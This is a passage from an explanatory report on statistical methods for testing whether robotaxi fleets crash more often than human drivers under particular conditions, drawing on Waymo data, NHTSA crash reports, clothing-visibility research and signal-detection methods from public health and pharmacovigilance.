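Strata multiply quickly. Ten factors with three levels each make 59,049 strata, and most of them would contain no human crashes at all. Regression avoids this by estimating an effect for each factor from all the data at once:

log μ = log n + β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

In this equation, μ is the expected number of crashes in one row of the data, n is the number of encounters, and each x describes a condition, such as 1 for a work zone and 0 elsewhere. The term log n, called the offset, has a fixed coefficient of 1, so doubling the encounters doubles the expected crashes. Each β is the logarithm of a rate ratio.

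When the model includes both work zones and orange clothing, the human crashes in the example give a rate ratio of 5 for work zones and 1 for orange clothing. If the evaluator leaves out work zones, the rate ratio for orange clothing rises to 3.4. The model also depends on the assumption that effects multiply. If work zones are five times as dangerous by day but fifteen times as dangerous at night, the evaluator has to add a term for the combination of work zone and night.

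The evaluator should fit the model to human drivers' crashes and then use it to predict the fleet's crashes. Fitting it to the fleet's own crashes would build a fault in handling orange clothing into the predictions as an ordinary effect of clothing, so the excess crashes would no longer show up.

Poisson regression assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Crash counts usually vary more than that, because places differ in ways the model leaves out. Negative binomial regression allows for the extra variation by setting the variance to μ + αμ², where μ is the expected count and α is estimated from the data. For an expected count of 9, the Poisson standard deviation is 3, which puts 27 crashes 6 standard deviations above the expected count. If α is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 5, and the same 27 crashes are 3.6 standard deviations above it.

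Human crash rates are also estimates. If the work-zone rate came from only 10 human crashes, its 95% confidence interval would run from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. A baseline therefore needs to be calculated from far more miles of human driving than the fleet has driven.

### How clothing affects human drivers

Crash reports rarely record what a pedestrian was wearing. The evaluator must therefore assume that human drivers hit people in orange as often as anyone else in the same stratum, or take an adjustment from research on clothing.

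Most of that research measures how soon drivers notice people. Cochrane's *Increasing pedestrian and cyclist visibility to prevent deaths and injuries*, a review last updated in 2009, found 42 trials of drivers' responses. Fluorescent yellow, red and orange helped drivers detect people by day. At night, lamps and retroreflective materials, which reflect headlight beams back towards the driver, worked better. The reviewers found no trial that counted crashes.

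Dark clothing makes pedestrians harder to see at night because it reduces their contrast with the background. Researchers often measure this as Weber contrast, the difference in brightness between an object and its background divided by the background's brightness. In the night-driving simulator used for *Contrast Sensitivity and Night Driving in Older People*, a man in grey had a contrast of 81% and a man in black 29%.

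The position of reflective material also matters. Strips on the wrists, knees and ankles move as a person walks, and drivers recognise the motion as human. Williams and colleagues review studies in which moving road workers were about three times as visible with strips on their limbs as with strips on the torso alone. One study they cite found that pedestrians whose only reflective clothing was a vest were as hard to notice as those with none.

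Williams and colleagues also tested coloured lights by having drivers on a Virginia test track call out when they saw a worker in a simulated work zone. In the simplest work zone, drivers facing a work truck's headlights spotted a worker with a green shoulder light from 818 feet on average, compared with 571 feet for a white light. Amber and white lights on the truck probably made those colours harder to pick out on the worker. But in a busier work zone, drivers spotted red from the shortest distance, 496 feet, although the truck had no red light facing them. So the hue of a lamp can affect how far away human drivers notice a worker, though this tells us little about jackets in daylight.

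Seeing somebody sooner should prevent crashes, but studies of actual crashes disagree. One of them, *The role of conspicuity in preventing bicycle crashes involving a motor vehicle* (Tin Tin, Woodward and Ameratunga, 2014), is a cohort study that followed New Zealand cyclists for a median of 6.4 years. In the table, a relative risk below 1 means people in conspicuous clothing crashed less.

| Study | Design | Participants | Relative risk (95% interval) |
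|---|---|---|---|
| Lahrmann and colleagues | Randomised trial of a yellow jacket | 6,793 cyclists | 0.62 (0.39–1.00) |
| Wells and colleagues | Case-control | 463 crashed motorcyclists, 1,233 others | 0.63 (0.42–0.94) |
| Miller and colleagues | Case-control | 76 crashed cyclists, 272 others | 2.4 (1.1–5.6) |
| Tin Tin and colleagues | Cohort | 2,590 cyclists | 1.03 (0.68–1.54) |

The Danish trial deserves the most weight because it assigned the jackets at random. Lahrmann and colleagues gave jackets to 3,402 volunteers and promised the other 3,391 one a year later. Both groups reported their crashes online every month. The jacket group had 43 injury crashes involving another road user, compared with 83 in the control group.

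The jacket group also reported fewer injuries from crashes with nobody else involved, 80 against 96, although a jacket can hardly prevent crashes such as skidding on ice. The researchers suspected that volunteers who believed in the jacket had reported selectively. They therefore multiplied the control group's 83 crashes involving others by 80/96, which gives about 69. Dividing the jacket group's 43 crashes by 69 gives the 0.62 in the table. *The effect of a yellow bicycle jacket on cyclist accidents* (2018), another paper on the trial, reports a reduction of 47% before the correction and 38% after it. The correction is sensible but rough, since people may not misreport both kinds of crash to the same degree.

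The jacket seemed to work in daylight, with a relative risk of 0.57 (0.34 to 0.96). The estimate at night was similar, at 0.60, but the interval was too wide (0.20 to 1.83) to show whether the jacket helped after dark. The relative risk for crashes with motor vehicles was 0.52. Cyclists who wore the jacket most had an even lower risk, but that comparison is weaker because how often they wore it wasn't randomized.

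In the other studies, people chose their own clothes. Wells and colleagues found a relative risk of 0.50 for motorcyclists in reflective or fluorescent clothing when they adjusted only for age, and 0.63 when they also adjusted for factors such as alcohol, experience, speed limit and weather. Apparently, careful riders wear brighter clothes, and some of the reduction in risk came from their care rather than their clothing. Among the New Zealand cyclists, the most conspicuous group seemed to have a higher risk in Auckland and a lower one elsewhere, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

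There is less evidence on colour itself. Wells and colleagues found no link between the colour of motorcyclists' clothing and their risk, with a relative risk of 0.97 for light tops compared with dark ones. But about 80% of the riders they surveyed at the roadside wore black, blue or brown tops, so the study could easily have missed an effect of bright colours. Miller and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which light-coloured tops seemed to protect cyclists in daylight, while red, yellow or orange tops were associated with higher odds of a collision in darkness. *A new approach in analyzing the accident severity of pedestrian crashes* links contrasting clothing to less severe outcomes. That result concerns the severity of crashes rather than their likelihood, though a driver who sees a pedestrian sooner may also brake sooner.

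### Ordinary and strange clothing patterns

Human drivers hit a disproportionate number of people in dark clothes at night, so the expected count for that group should be higher. If human drivers hit people in black twice as often as other people on the same unlit roads, a fleet that does the same has an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.

For fluorescent clothing by day, the adjustment lowers the expected count instead. Suppose the yellow jacket's ratio of 0.62 also applied to people in orange in the work-zone example, while everyone else's risk stayed the same. Their expected count would fall from 9 to 5.6, and 9 crashes would be 1.6 times the expected number. With numbers this small, that could still be chance, and a result from Danish cyclists might well not apply to American road workers. But an adjustment in this direction makes any excess harder to explain by human driving. The automatic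 braking systems that showed signs of missing people in high-visibility clothes on the IIHS test track would be failing around people whom human drivers are usually less likely to hit.

The strangest pattern would be a system hitting pedestrians in one colour more often than others in daylight, even when their clothes contrast equally with the background. For example, two pedestrians might be on the same grey road at noon, one in an orange jacket and the other in a green jacket of the same brightness. Human observers seem to rely mostly on contrast in brightness. In simulated sunset light, people with colour vision defects found pairs of colours more visible when the two colours differed more in brightness, and *High visibility colored fabrics for normal trichromats* reports very similar results for people with normal colour vision. A human driver might notice one jacket slightly sooner,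 but nothing in the crash research suggests that drivers would hit the person in the other jacket several times as often. An automated system could hit the person in orange that much more often if its detection software had learned from too few examples of orange.

Equal contrast is a demanding condition because clothing colour alone doesn't determine contrast. An orange jacket that stands out on an empty road may be hard for both people and cameras to pick out among orange cones and barrels. The evaluator therefore has to measure the contrast at the place and time of each encounter.

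### Factors missing from the model

A crash excess that a model leaves unexplained may come from factors the model omits rather than from a fault in the driver. If a robotaxi fleet had an excess like the one in the Nottingham study of cyclists, somebody would surely blame the cameras. Miller and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.2 for reflective or fluorescent items, which rose to 2.4 after they adjusted for age, sex, deprivation, the danger of the route and previous crashes. Bright clothing probably doesn't attract cars. The researchers suggest that cyclists who wear it may choose busier roads or ride less cautiously because they feel visible. They also recruited only 76 of the 218 crashed cyclists they had planned for.

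Adding a factor to the model can hide a fault if the factor is a consequence of that fault. For example, if a vehicle brakes late for people wearing orange, a model that included how late it braked would explain most of those crashes, so they would no longer stand out as a pattern.

The evaluator can, however, work out how strong a missing factor would have to be. In the work-zone example, human drivers hit only 10 people inside work zones. Even if all 10 wore orange, raising the expected count from 9 to 27 would require 17 of the 98 people hit elsewhere to have worn orange too. Outside work zones, human drivers would then have to be about 21 times as likely to hit someone in orange as anyone else, and it is hard to think of an ordinary factor that strong.

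This reasoning assumes that, within each stratum, the fleet and the human drivers meet people in similar circumstances. If the fleet passes most road crews at night and human drivers pass most of them by day, the work-zone rate of 5 per 10,000 is the wrong rate for the fleet. The evaluator would have to split work zones by time of day and recalculate the expected count.

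## What comparisons of driverless and human crash records show

To calculate an expected crash count for a real fleet, an evaluator needs the fleet's crashes, human drivers' crashes, and the miles each group drove. In the United States, these come from separate records that use different criteria for what counts as a crash.

Companies report their own crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which covers crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA wanted prompt notice of crashes, and until June 2025 companies had to report almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. An amendment has since set damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers.

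Human drivers underreport crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Researchers get data on the reported crashes from state databases or from the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS), a national sample of police reports. The current edition of NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual* (2026) covers 2016 to 2024. Researchers can't break CRSS data down by state or city, which makes the data harder to compare with the record of a fleet that operates in only a handful of cities.

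Mileage data is the scarcest, because companies don't have to disclose it. Waymo publishes its driverless miles, but other companies publish little or nothing, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

### What the records hold about a struck pedestrian

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines the 137 fields in the public file as it stood in June 2025, just before the amended order took effect. One field shows whether the vehicle hit a pedestrian. Another gives the pedestrian's movement: crossing the road, waiting to cross, moving alongside the road, moving on the pavement, or doing something else in the roadway. Others cover light, weather, speed, the speed limit, whether the road was a work zone, and the worst injury.

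There is no field for the pedestrian's clothing, age or sex. These details can appear only in a narrative of up to 4,000 characters, which the company writes and can ask NHTSA to withhold as confidential. The work-zone field would help an evaluator check whether road workers explain an excess of people in orange, but only if the evaluator already knew which pedestrians wore orange.

Records of human crashes are slightly better. *What's Non-Motorists?*, an unofficial guide to crash data, lists dark clothing and reflective gear among the details for pedestrians. Those entries might help test whether an ADS misses people in dark clothes at night, but they don't distinguish an orange jacket from a green one.

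Clothing colour would not be hard to collect, since at least one US federal questionnaire already asks people the colour of their top and coat and whether they wore anything reflective. The Crash Investigation Sampling System, a federal programme that investigates a sample of crashes in depth, would be a natural place to record the answers. According to NHTSA's *Nonmotorist Crashes in the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System*, the programme expanded to 40 sites in 2024 and began to include crashes that kill or injure pedestrians. The sample is small and will contain few robotaxis, but it could improve the human-driver baseline for clothing.

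### Crash rates where mileage exists

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. They began with the reports of every company that filed under the order. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that were off public roads, were not real crashes or happened under manual driving, which left 736.

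The three researchers then read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors. At least two had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of those, 64 involved Waymo's driverless vehicles, which had covered about 50 million miles in total.

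The human baseline covers police-reported crashes in the same urban areas over about 222 billion miles. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Multiplying the human rates by Waymo's miles gives the expected counts in the table.

| Crash | Expected | Recorded | Ratio (95% interval) |
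|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 203 | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting another car from behind | 22 | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 22 | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side impact or angled | 59 | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 27 | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 4.2 | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 2.5 | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The two rear-end rows count only crashes between two vehicles. Cyclists are the only group in the table with a ratio above 1, but three crashes are far too few to show a problem. The single pedestrian crash is also too little evidence to show that pedestrians are safe.

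Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above, based on two crashes. Differences in police records may explain the smaller difference in San Francisco. Arizona drivers had to report damage above $300 and California drivers only damage above $1,000, so Phoenix's records should include more minor human crashes. Consistent with this, injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area and only 29% in Phoenix. Counting only injury crashes nearly closes the gap between the two cities, with Waymo's rate 76% below the human rate in San Francisco and 81% below in Phoenix.

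Differences in lighting could be misleading in a similar way. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. The system may be weaker at night, or robotaxis may do more of their driving then. Teoh and colleagues could not tell which because they had no mileage by time of day. If, for example, human drivers covered 25% of their miles in the dark and Waymo covered 38%, Waymo's advantage would be about the same by day and by night.

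### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's newer comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. By its count, crashes that injured anyone were 82% below the human rate, and crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% below. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, against an expected 93, and nine injured cyclists, against an expected 65. The cyclist figures suggest the ratio of 1.19 in the table was due to chance, although Waymo counts only crashes with injuries.

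Waymo has a stake in these results, but it publishes the mileage and a list of the crashes, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. The baseline is the most debatable choice. Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most, and it adds an estimate of the injury crashes that human drivers don't report. For San Francisco this produces a baseline of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27.

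Unreported crashes explain only a small part of that difference, since allowing for them would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Much of the rest probably comes from location. The area that Teoh and colleagues used includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco, where traffic is denser. Depending on how much more dangerous the city's streets are, one baseline may be too low or the other too high. But Waymo's San Francisco rate is 0.67, about half of even the lower baseline.

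Waymo also pools data from all its software releases, because splitting it by release would leave too few crashes in each. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it makes patterns harder to find, since a fault that existed in one release for two months would be diluted by years of other driving.

### Comparing the mix of crashes

For companies that don't publish mileage, an evaluator can still compare the mix of crash types. The usual measure is a share ratio, which is the share of a fleet's crashes that are of one type divided by the same share for human drivers. If R is the fleet's overall crash rate as a multiple of the human rate, and Rₖ is the same multiple for crashes of type k, the share ratio is:

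Sₖ = Rₖ ÷ R

A fleet can have a share ratio above 1 for a type of crash and still have fewer crashes of that type than human drivers do. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's figures and about a sixth of the expected ones, so their share ratio is about 2.9. But Waymo had only 88 rear-end collisions, compared with an expected 169. Their share is high because other types of crash were even further below their expected numbers.

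Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* applies this method to every company that reports under the Standing General Order. It compares 828 ADS incidents from 2021 to 2024 with human crashes from CRSS. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each narrative and assigned the crash to one of CRSS's types. Because companies report many trivial contacts, Jang counted only crashes serious enough for a police report, and tried several definitions of "serious enough". One kind required an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, while another used written rules for what a reasonable person would report. Jang also used two definitions of "driverless".

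Two differences appeared in every combination. Turn-across-path crashes, typically caused by a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, and single-vehicle crashes, such as running into a pole, both made up a smaller share of ADS crashes than of human crashes. Under the main definition of driverless, the ADS share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share for turn-across-path crashes and 0.19 to 0.56 times for single-vehicle crashes. The mileage-based table above gives a similar ratio for crashes involving only one vehicle (0.15 ÷ 0.32 = 0.47).

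The single-vehicle result is the firmer of the two. Jang checked the language model's labels against the recorded fields and found that it had labelled too many crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its mistakes makes the difference larger. No recorded field identifies turn-across-path crashes, so as a rough check Jang counted every collision with another vehicle in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn. The ratio was 0.57 to 0.76 in the main comparisons, but it rose to 1.24 when Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which ADS vehicles crash. With that reweighting, the finding depends on the language model having classified the narratives correctly.

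### Quasi-induced exposure

A share ratio doesn't measure how often the ADS runs into other cars relative to how much it drives. When mileage data are missing, an evaluator can use quasi-induced exposure, which treats how often other vehicles hit the fleet's vehicles from behind as a proxy for how much the fleet drives. The evaluator divides the number of rear-end crashes in which the fleet's vehicles struck another vehicle by the number in which another vehicle struck them.

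For human drivers as a whole, the ratio of striking to struck cars in rear-end crashes is 1, because each crash between two of them has one of each. For driverless vehicles, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means they hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit.

Quasi-induced exposure would make an ADS that brakes abruptly look safer than it is, because the system would be struck more often per mile and the method would overestimate how far it had driven. Waymo's mileage can be used to check for this bias. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo vehicles struck another car twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, though, other drivers struck them 40% less often than they struck human-driven cars. The method therefore seems to have understated Waymo's advantage, since by mileage its vehicles struck other cars at 0.09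 times the human rate. Thirteen crashes are too few to settle the question, and other companies' vehicles may brake differently.

Jang used the recorded points of contact to determine which vehicle struck the other, because the narratives proved misleading. The contact points identified the ADS vehicle as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model identified it as such from the narratives in only 7 of them. Jang attributes the difference to how companies describe the crashes.

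Searching the narratives for mentions of clothing could lead to the same problem. A company whose vehicle hits a pedestrian at night has more reason to mention dark clothes than to mention an orange jacket. A count of the colours in the narratives might therefore overstate how many of the pedestrians wore black.

### How record-keeping creates false patterns

The clearest false pattern in Jang's data involves reversing. Under one definition of a serious crash, the share of crashes in which a vehicle was backing up was 10.3 times as high for ADS crashes as for human ones. An evaluator might reasonably have looked for a fault in the rear sensors.

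The excess arose because Jang's definition counted any tow as a sign of severity, so it included minor ADS crashes but left out similar human ones. A human driver whose car gets a small dent in a car park usually drives home, but a robotaxi company may have its vehicle towed after the same bump because a sensor is out of line or the vehicle can't resume driving itself. In the full set of ADS reports, only the ADS vehicle was towed after 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle after 159.

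When Jang counted a tow only if the other vehicle was towed, no reversing crashes remained. Sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, which had also looked too common, fell from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times. The amended order still makes a tow a reason to report a crash, according to a 2026 NHTSA filing, so later data will need the same care.

Differences in reporting could also distort comparisons by clothing. If building firms required their workers to report every slight contact with a vehicle, and other pedestrians didn't report such contacts, people in orange would be over-represented in the reports even if robotaxis responded to everyone alike. Comparisons of pedestrian crashes are already prone to this error, because the order required companies to report any involvement of a pedestrian, however slight. Teoh and colleagues found 39 pedestrian crashes in the reports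 and judged that only 6 might have been reported to the police. Comparing all 39 with police records would make pedestrian crashes look more than six times as common as a like-for-like count would suggest.

Another false pattern can arise because companies fill in the driver field of crash reports differently. For driverless crashes, Waymo enters "None", while Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects only the reports marked "None" gets 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including reports that list a remote operator raises the total to 576. The companies had different kinds of crashes, so this choice can change the result, and what looks like a general pattern in driverless crashes may be specific to one company. Teoh and colleagues found, for example, that reversing accounted for 12% of Cruise's police-reportable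 driverless crashes and 2% of Waymo's.

Empty cars distort comparisons of crash severity because they have no occupants to injure. Jang found injuries in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but about half of the driverless vehicles were empty. Among those with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. They may also make pedestrians look unusually exposed, because anyone injured in a crash with an empty car must be outside it.

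### Dawn, dusk and turns

An earlier study seems to contradict Jang's finding about turns. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, reported that ADS crashes were 5.25 times as frequent as human ones at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as frequent during turns. They found ADS crashes less likely in most other situations.

Their crash data cover 2,100 automated vehicles, of which 1,099 had an ADS and 1,001 had only driver assistance. Even some of the ADS-equipped vehicles were being driven by a person when they crashed. The ADS was switched off in 72% of the crashes where an ADS-equipped car ran into a human-driven car from behind. Jang excluded driver assistance and based the main comparisons on driverless operation.

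The two studies also measure different things. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched automated crashes with human crashes in similar circumstances and estimated how much more likely each feature was in the automated crashes. Their turning category covers movements before a crash, so it can include a car hit from behind while waiting to finish a turn. Jang's category covers only collisions in which one vehicle cuts across another's path. A cautious ADS could have fewer collisions with oncoming traffic and still be hit from behind more often while turning. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that overcautious turning may lead to rear-end crashes.

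The result for dawn and dusk is harder to accept. In the raw data, 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at those times, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. The fivefold excess appears only in the statistical model, so it depends heavily on how the model adjusts for other factors. The data also contain only crashes, so even a correct odds ratio could mean that ADS vehicles did more of their driving at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras may adapt too slowly to changing light, a plausible explanation that a track test could check.

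### Features nobody recorded

Comparisons like these can find patterns only in details that both sets of records include, such as the type of crash, the light, the road or the city. Driving more miles wouldn't reveal a pattern linked to clothing, because the records of the additional crashes wouldn't include what people were wearing.

Waymo vehicles injured pedestrians in seven crashes. If 4% of the pedestrians they passed wore orange, and clothing made no difference to human drivers, human drivers would have injured about 3.7 people in orange over the same distance. If the pedestrians in three of Waymo's seven crashes had worn orange, the observed-to-expected ratio would be 0.8, and the fleet would seem to have no problem. But if the software treated all colours alike, three or more out of seven would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. Nobody could detect this pattern from the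 public file.

An evaluator could check whether clothing colour is related to these crashes without a new database, because there are only seven. The federal form already has a field for whether video of a crash exists, and Waymo says its sensors capture each one. The evaluator could watch the footage, note what each pedestrian was wearing, and compare the colours with those in sample footage of people Waymo's vehicles passed safely.

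## Searching crash records for a pattern nobody named beforehand

Checking what seven pedestrians wore is easy once somebody suspects clothing. But the feature that matters might be one that nobody has thought of, such as an umbrella, a wheelchair or a long coat, perhaps only at dusk. To find such a pattern, an evaluator has to list the features that the records and video can supply and test them all, alone and in combination.

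The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Ten features with five values each (five clothing colours, five kinds of light and so on) give 50 single values, 1,125 pairs such as orange clothing at dusk, and 15,000 triples. A real pattern may also span several values of one feature, such as orange or yellow. Five colours can form 31 sets, so four features with five values each define 31⁴ groups, or about 920,000. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, use an example of this size to explain why checking every group soon becomes impractical. Adding a fifth feature raises the total to about 29 million.

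Other fields have methods for searches like this. Public-health researchers scan for clusters of disease, drug regulators look for unknown side effects, and retailers look for products that customers buy together. The table shows how each method would apply to crashes.

| Method | Input | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup scan | Crashes with their features, and an expected count for every combination | Likelihood ratio | The group with the strongest excess, and a p-value for the whole search |
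| Disproportionality ratio | Crashes with and without a feature, for the fleet and for a comparison group | Ratio of two shares | A list of features above a threshold |
| Association rules | Crashes with their features | Support, confidence and lift | A list of "if this, then that" rules |

### Subgroup scans

*Semantic Scan* (2016) describes how public-health workers use scan statistics to find places with too many cases of breast cancer, leukaemia or West Nile virus. A subgroup scan does the same for sets of people who share features. If a group has O crashes against an expected count of E, and O is the larger, its score is:

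F = O × ln(O ÷ E) − (O − E)

The score compares the expected crash rate with a rate O ÷ E times as high and measures how much better the second fits the data. Eight observed crashes against an expected 2 score 5.1. Thirty observed crashes against an expected 15 score 5.8, because a doubling in a large group can be stronger evidence than a quadrupling in a small one.

The scan can also combine weak signals. Suppose the fleet hit 8 people in orange, 5 in yellow and 3 in red, where the evaluator expected 2, 2 and 3. Yellow alone scores only 1.6. Orange and yellow together have 13 crashes where 4 were expected, which scores 6.3, higher than orange alone. Adding red lowers the score to 4.2, so the scan would return "orange or yellow", which might lead someone to consider high-visibility clothing as the common factor.

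To save time, the scan sorts the colours by their observed-to-expected ratios. The best set is always the top one, the top two, the top three or so on down the list, so the scan checks only five sets instead of 31. It keeps the best set of colours and repeats the process for light, road type and every other feature, cycling through them all until the score stops rising. The scan can get stuck on a group that is good but not the best, so analysts restart it from several random points.

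A high score proves little by itself, because it is the highest of the many scores the scan computes. To allow for this, the analyst simulates perhaps 1,000 crash records in which the expected counts are correct and there is no pattern, and runs the entire search on each. If fewer than 5% of the simulated records produce a best score as high as the real one, the group is statistically significant at the usual level.

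Neill and Herlands (2017), in *Machine Learning for Drug Overdose Surveillance*, tried such a scan on records that resemble crash records. The records covered about 2,000 fatal overdoses in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and listed each victim's age group, sex, race, postcode and date of death, and which of 27 drugs were present. The scan found two clusters of fentanyl deaths that officials already knew about. It also found a small cluster that nobody had identified, among elderly black men near downtown Pittsburgh in early 2015.

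The scan, however, took its expected counts from the overdose deaths themselves. That works for detecting a sudden change, such as a new batch of fentanyl, but it could treat a long-standing pattern as normal. This is another reason to take a fleet's expected counts from human driving.

Zhang and Neill used their version to check COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,172 people. The scan found no significant error associated with race, the subject of most public argument about COMPAS. The tool did underestimate reoffending by men under 25 (50% predicted, 60% observed) and overestimate it among some women charged with misdemeanours (38% predicted, 21% observed).

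The group of women is less convincing than the group of men. It has only 202 members, and it includes risk scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 but not the scores in between, which is hard to explain except as a product of the search. Zhang and Neill already subtract points for complicated groups, which removed race and prior offences from the description. An evaluator searching crash records should be similarly suspicious of a group such as "orange or brown, on Tuesdays and Fridays", even if its p-value is low.

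### The ratios that drug regulators use

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects but usually don't know how many people took each drug without trouble. They therefore compare shares of reports. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, set out the standard ratios, which all start from four counts. For crashes, the counts might look like this:

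| | Victim in orange | Other victims |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet's pedestrian crashes | a = 8 | b = 92 |
| Human drivers' pedestrian crashes | c = 200 | d = 9,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio is a ÷ (a + b) divided by c ÷ (c + d), which here is 8% ÷ 2% = 4. It is calculated the same way as the share ratio for crash types and has the same weakness. The reporting odds ratio is (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d), or 4.3. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of the count a divided by the count expected if fleet and clothing were unrelated. Here it is about 2, which means the count is roughly four times the expected number.

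A common rule flags a combination when the proportional reporting ratio is at least 2, the chi-square statistic is at least 4, and there are at least three reports. The orange result passes easily, but so would a feature with 3 crashes where 0.5 were expected. Chance alone would produce a count that high about 1.4% of the time, so a search through 500 features that rare would flag about seven even if none had a real link to crashes.

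Some methods pull the ratio of observed to expected crashes towards 1 when it rests on little data. The multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, for example, estimates the strength of this pull from the whole database. A simple version adds 2 to both the observed and the expected count. Three crashes against an expected 0.5 then give a ratio of 2.0 instead of 6, and 8 against an expected 2 give 2.5 instead of 4, so the result based on 8 crashes now ranks above the one based on 3.

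Cutroneo and colleagues treat these ratios as a first screen. The ratios can't estimate risk, and specialists still have to read the individual reports and look for other explanations. The authors complain that many published studies skip this step and present a raised ratio as proof of harm. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a 14-item checklist that 34 experts agreed on to improve such studies. People who search crash records could use a similar checklist, with an item near the top for reporting how many features they searched.

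There are few enough ADS crash reports that reading every one is practical. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* counts 2,450 ADS incidents in the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2026, while the US drug database held about 18.3 million reports, excluding duplicates, when *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* used it. The small number of crash reports also makes the ratios much less stable.

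### Association rules

Association-rule mining looks for features that occur together. Each rule has the form "if A, then B", and analysts judge it by three numbers:

- support: the share of all records that have both A and B
- confidence: the share of records with A that also have B
- lift: the confidence divided by the share of all records that have B

A lift of 1 means that B is as common among records with A as among all records. In the table of pedestrian crashes, the rule "if the vehicle belongs to the fleet, then the victim wore orange" has a support of 0.08%, a confidence of 8% and a lift of 3.9. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of lift, so drug regulators and retailers arrived at the same measure in different ways.

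Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, applied the method to 2,380 records from federal crash reports from 2021 to July 2024, covering both driver assistance and automated driving. They first sorted the records into four groups with a clustering algorithm. Three groups were mostly Level 2 cars, many of them Teslas, and the fourth was mostly Level 4 vehicles. They kept every rule with a support of at least 5%, a confidence of at least 60% and a lift of at least 1.2. That left 9,165 rules, and they discussed the ones with the highest lift, about ten in each group.

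In the Level 4 group, the typical crash damaged the rear of the automated vehicle and the front of the other one. About 47% of these crashes happened at intersections, and 40% of the automated vehicles had stopped before the crash. In the Level 2 groups, crashes happened mostly on highways, and one group had many collisions with fixed objects on wet roads. The Level 4 findings agree with other evidence that human drivers often run into the back of robotaxis.

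Many of the highest-scoring rules are trivial. The top rule in the Level 4 group is that if Zoox, a robotaxi company, reported a crash on a dry road, the vehicle was a Toyota. Its lift is 13.3 and its confidence is 100%, because Zoox tested its software in Toyotas. Another rule connects rainy weather with wet roads. Lift is high for any strong connection, even one that is already well known.

The bigger problem is that the study has no measure of exposure. Palit and colleagues take the share of crashes at intersections as a sign that Level 4 vehicles struggle in mixed traffic. But robotaxis work in city centres, where intersections are on every block, and the study has neither their mileage nor a comparison with human drivers on the same streets. They also conclude that the systems in Jaguars are prone to rear-end collisions. Waymo was running Jaguars and had a large share of the driverless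 miles, so this result may only reflect how much Waymo drove.

Some of the data preparation could also create patterns. The researchers filled gaps in numerical fields with the most common value. Before clustering, they gave categories such as weather arbitrary numbers, so the algorithm treated some kinds of weather as more alike than others because their numbers were closer. They did not test how many of the 9,165 rules would have appeared by chance.

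Even with better data, their thresholds would exclude the orange fleet, because the orange rule's support of 0.08% is far below 5% and its confidence of 8% is far below 60%. Such thresholds suit a search for what is typical of crashes, and a pattern that harms a small group is not typical. An evaluator could lower the thresholds, but then many more rules would pass by chance.

### Patterns that luck produces

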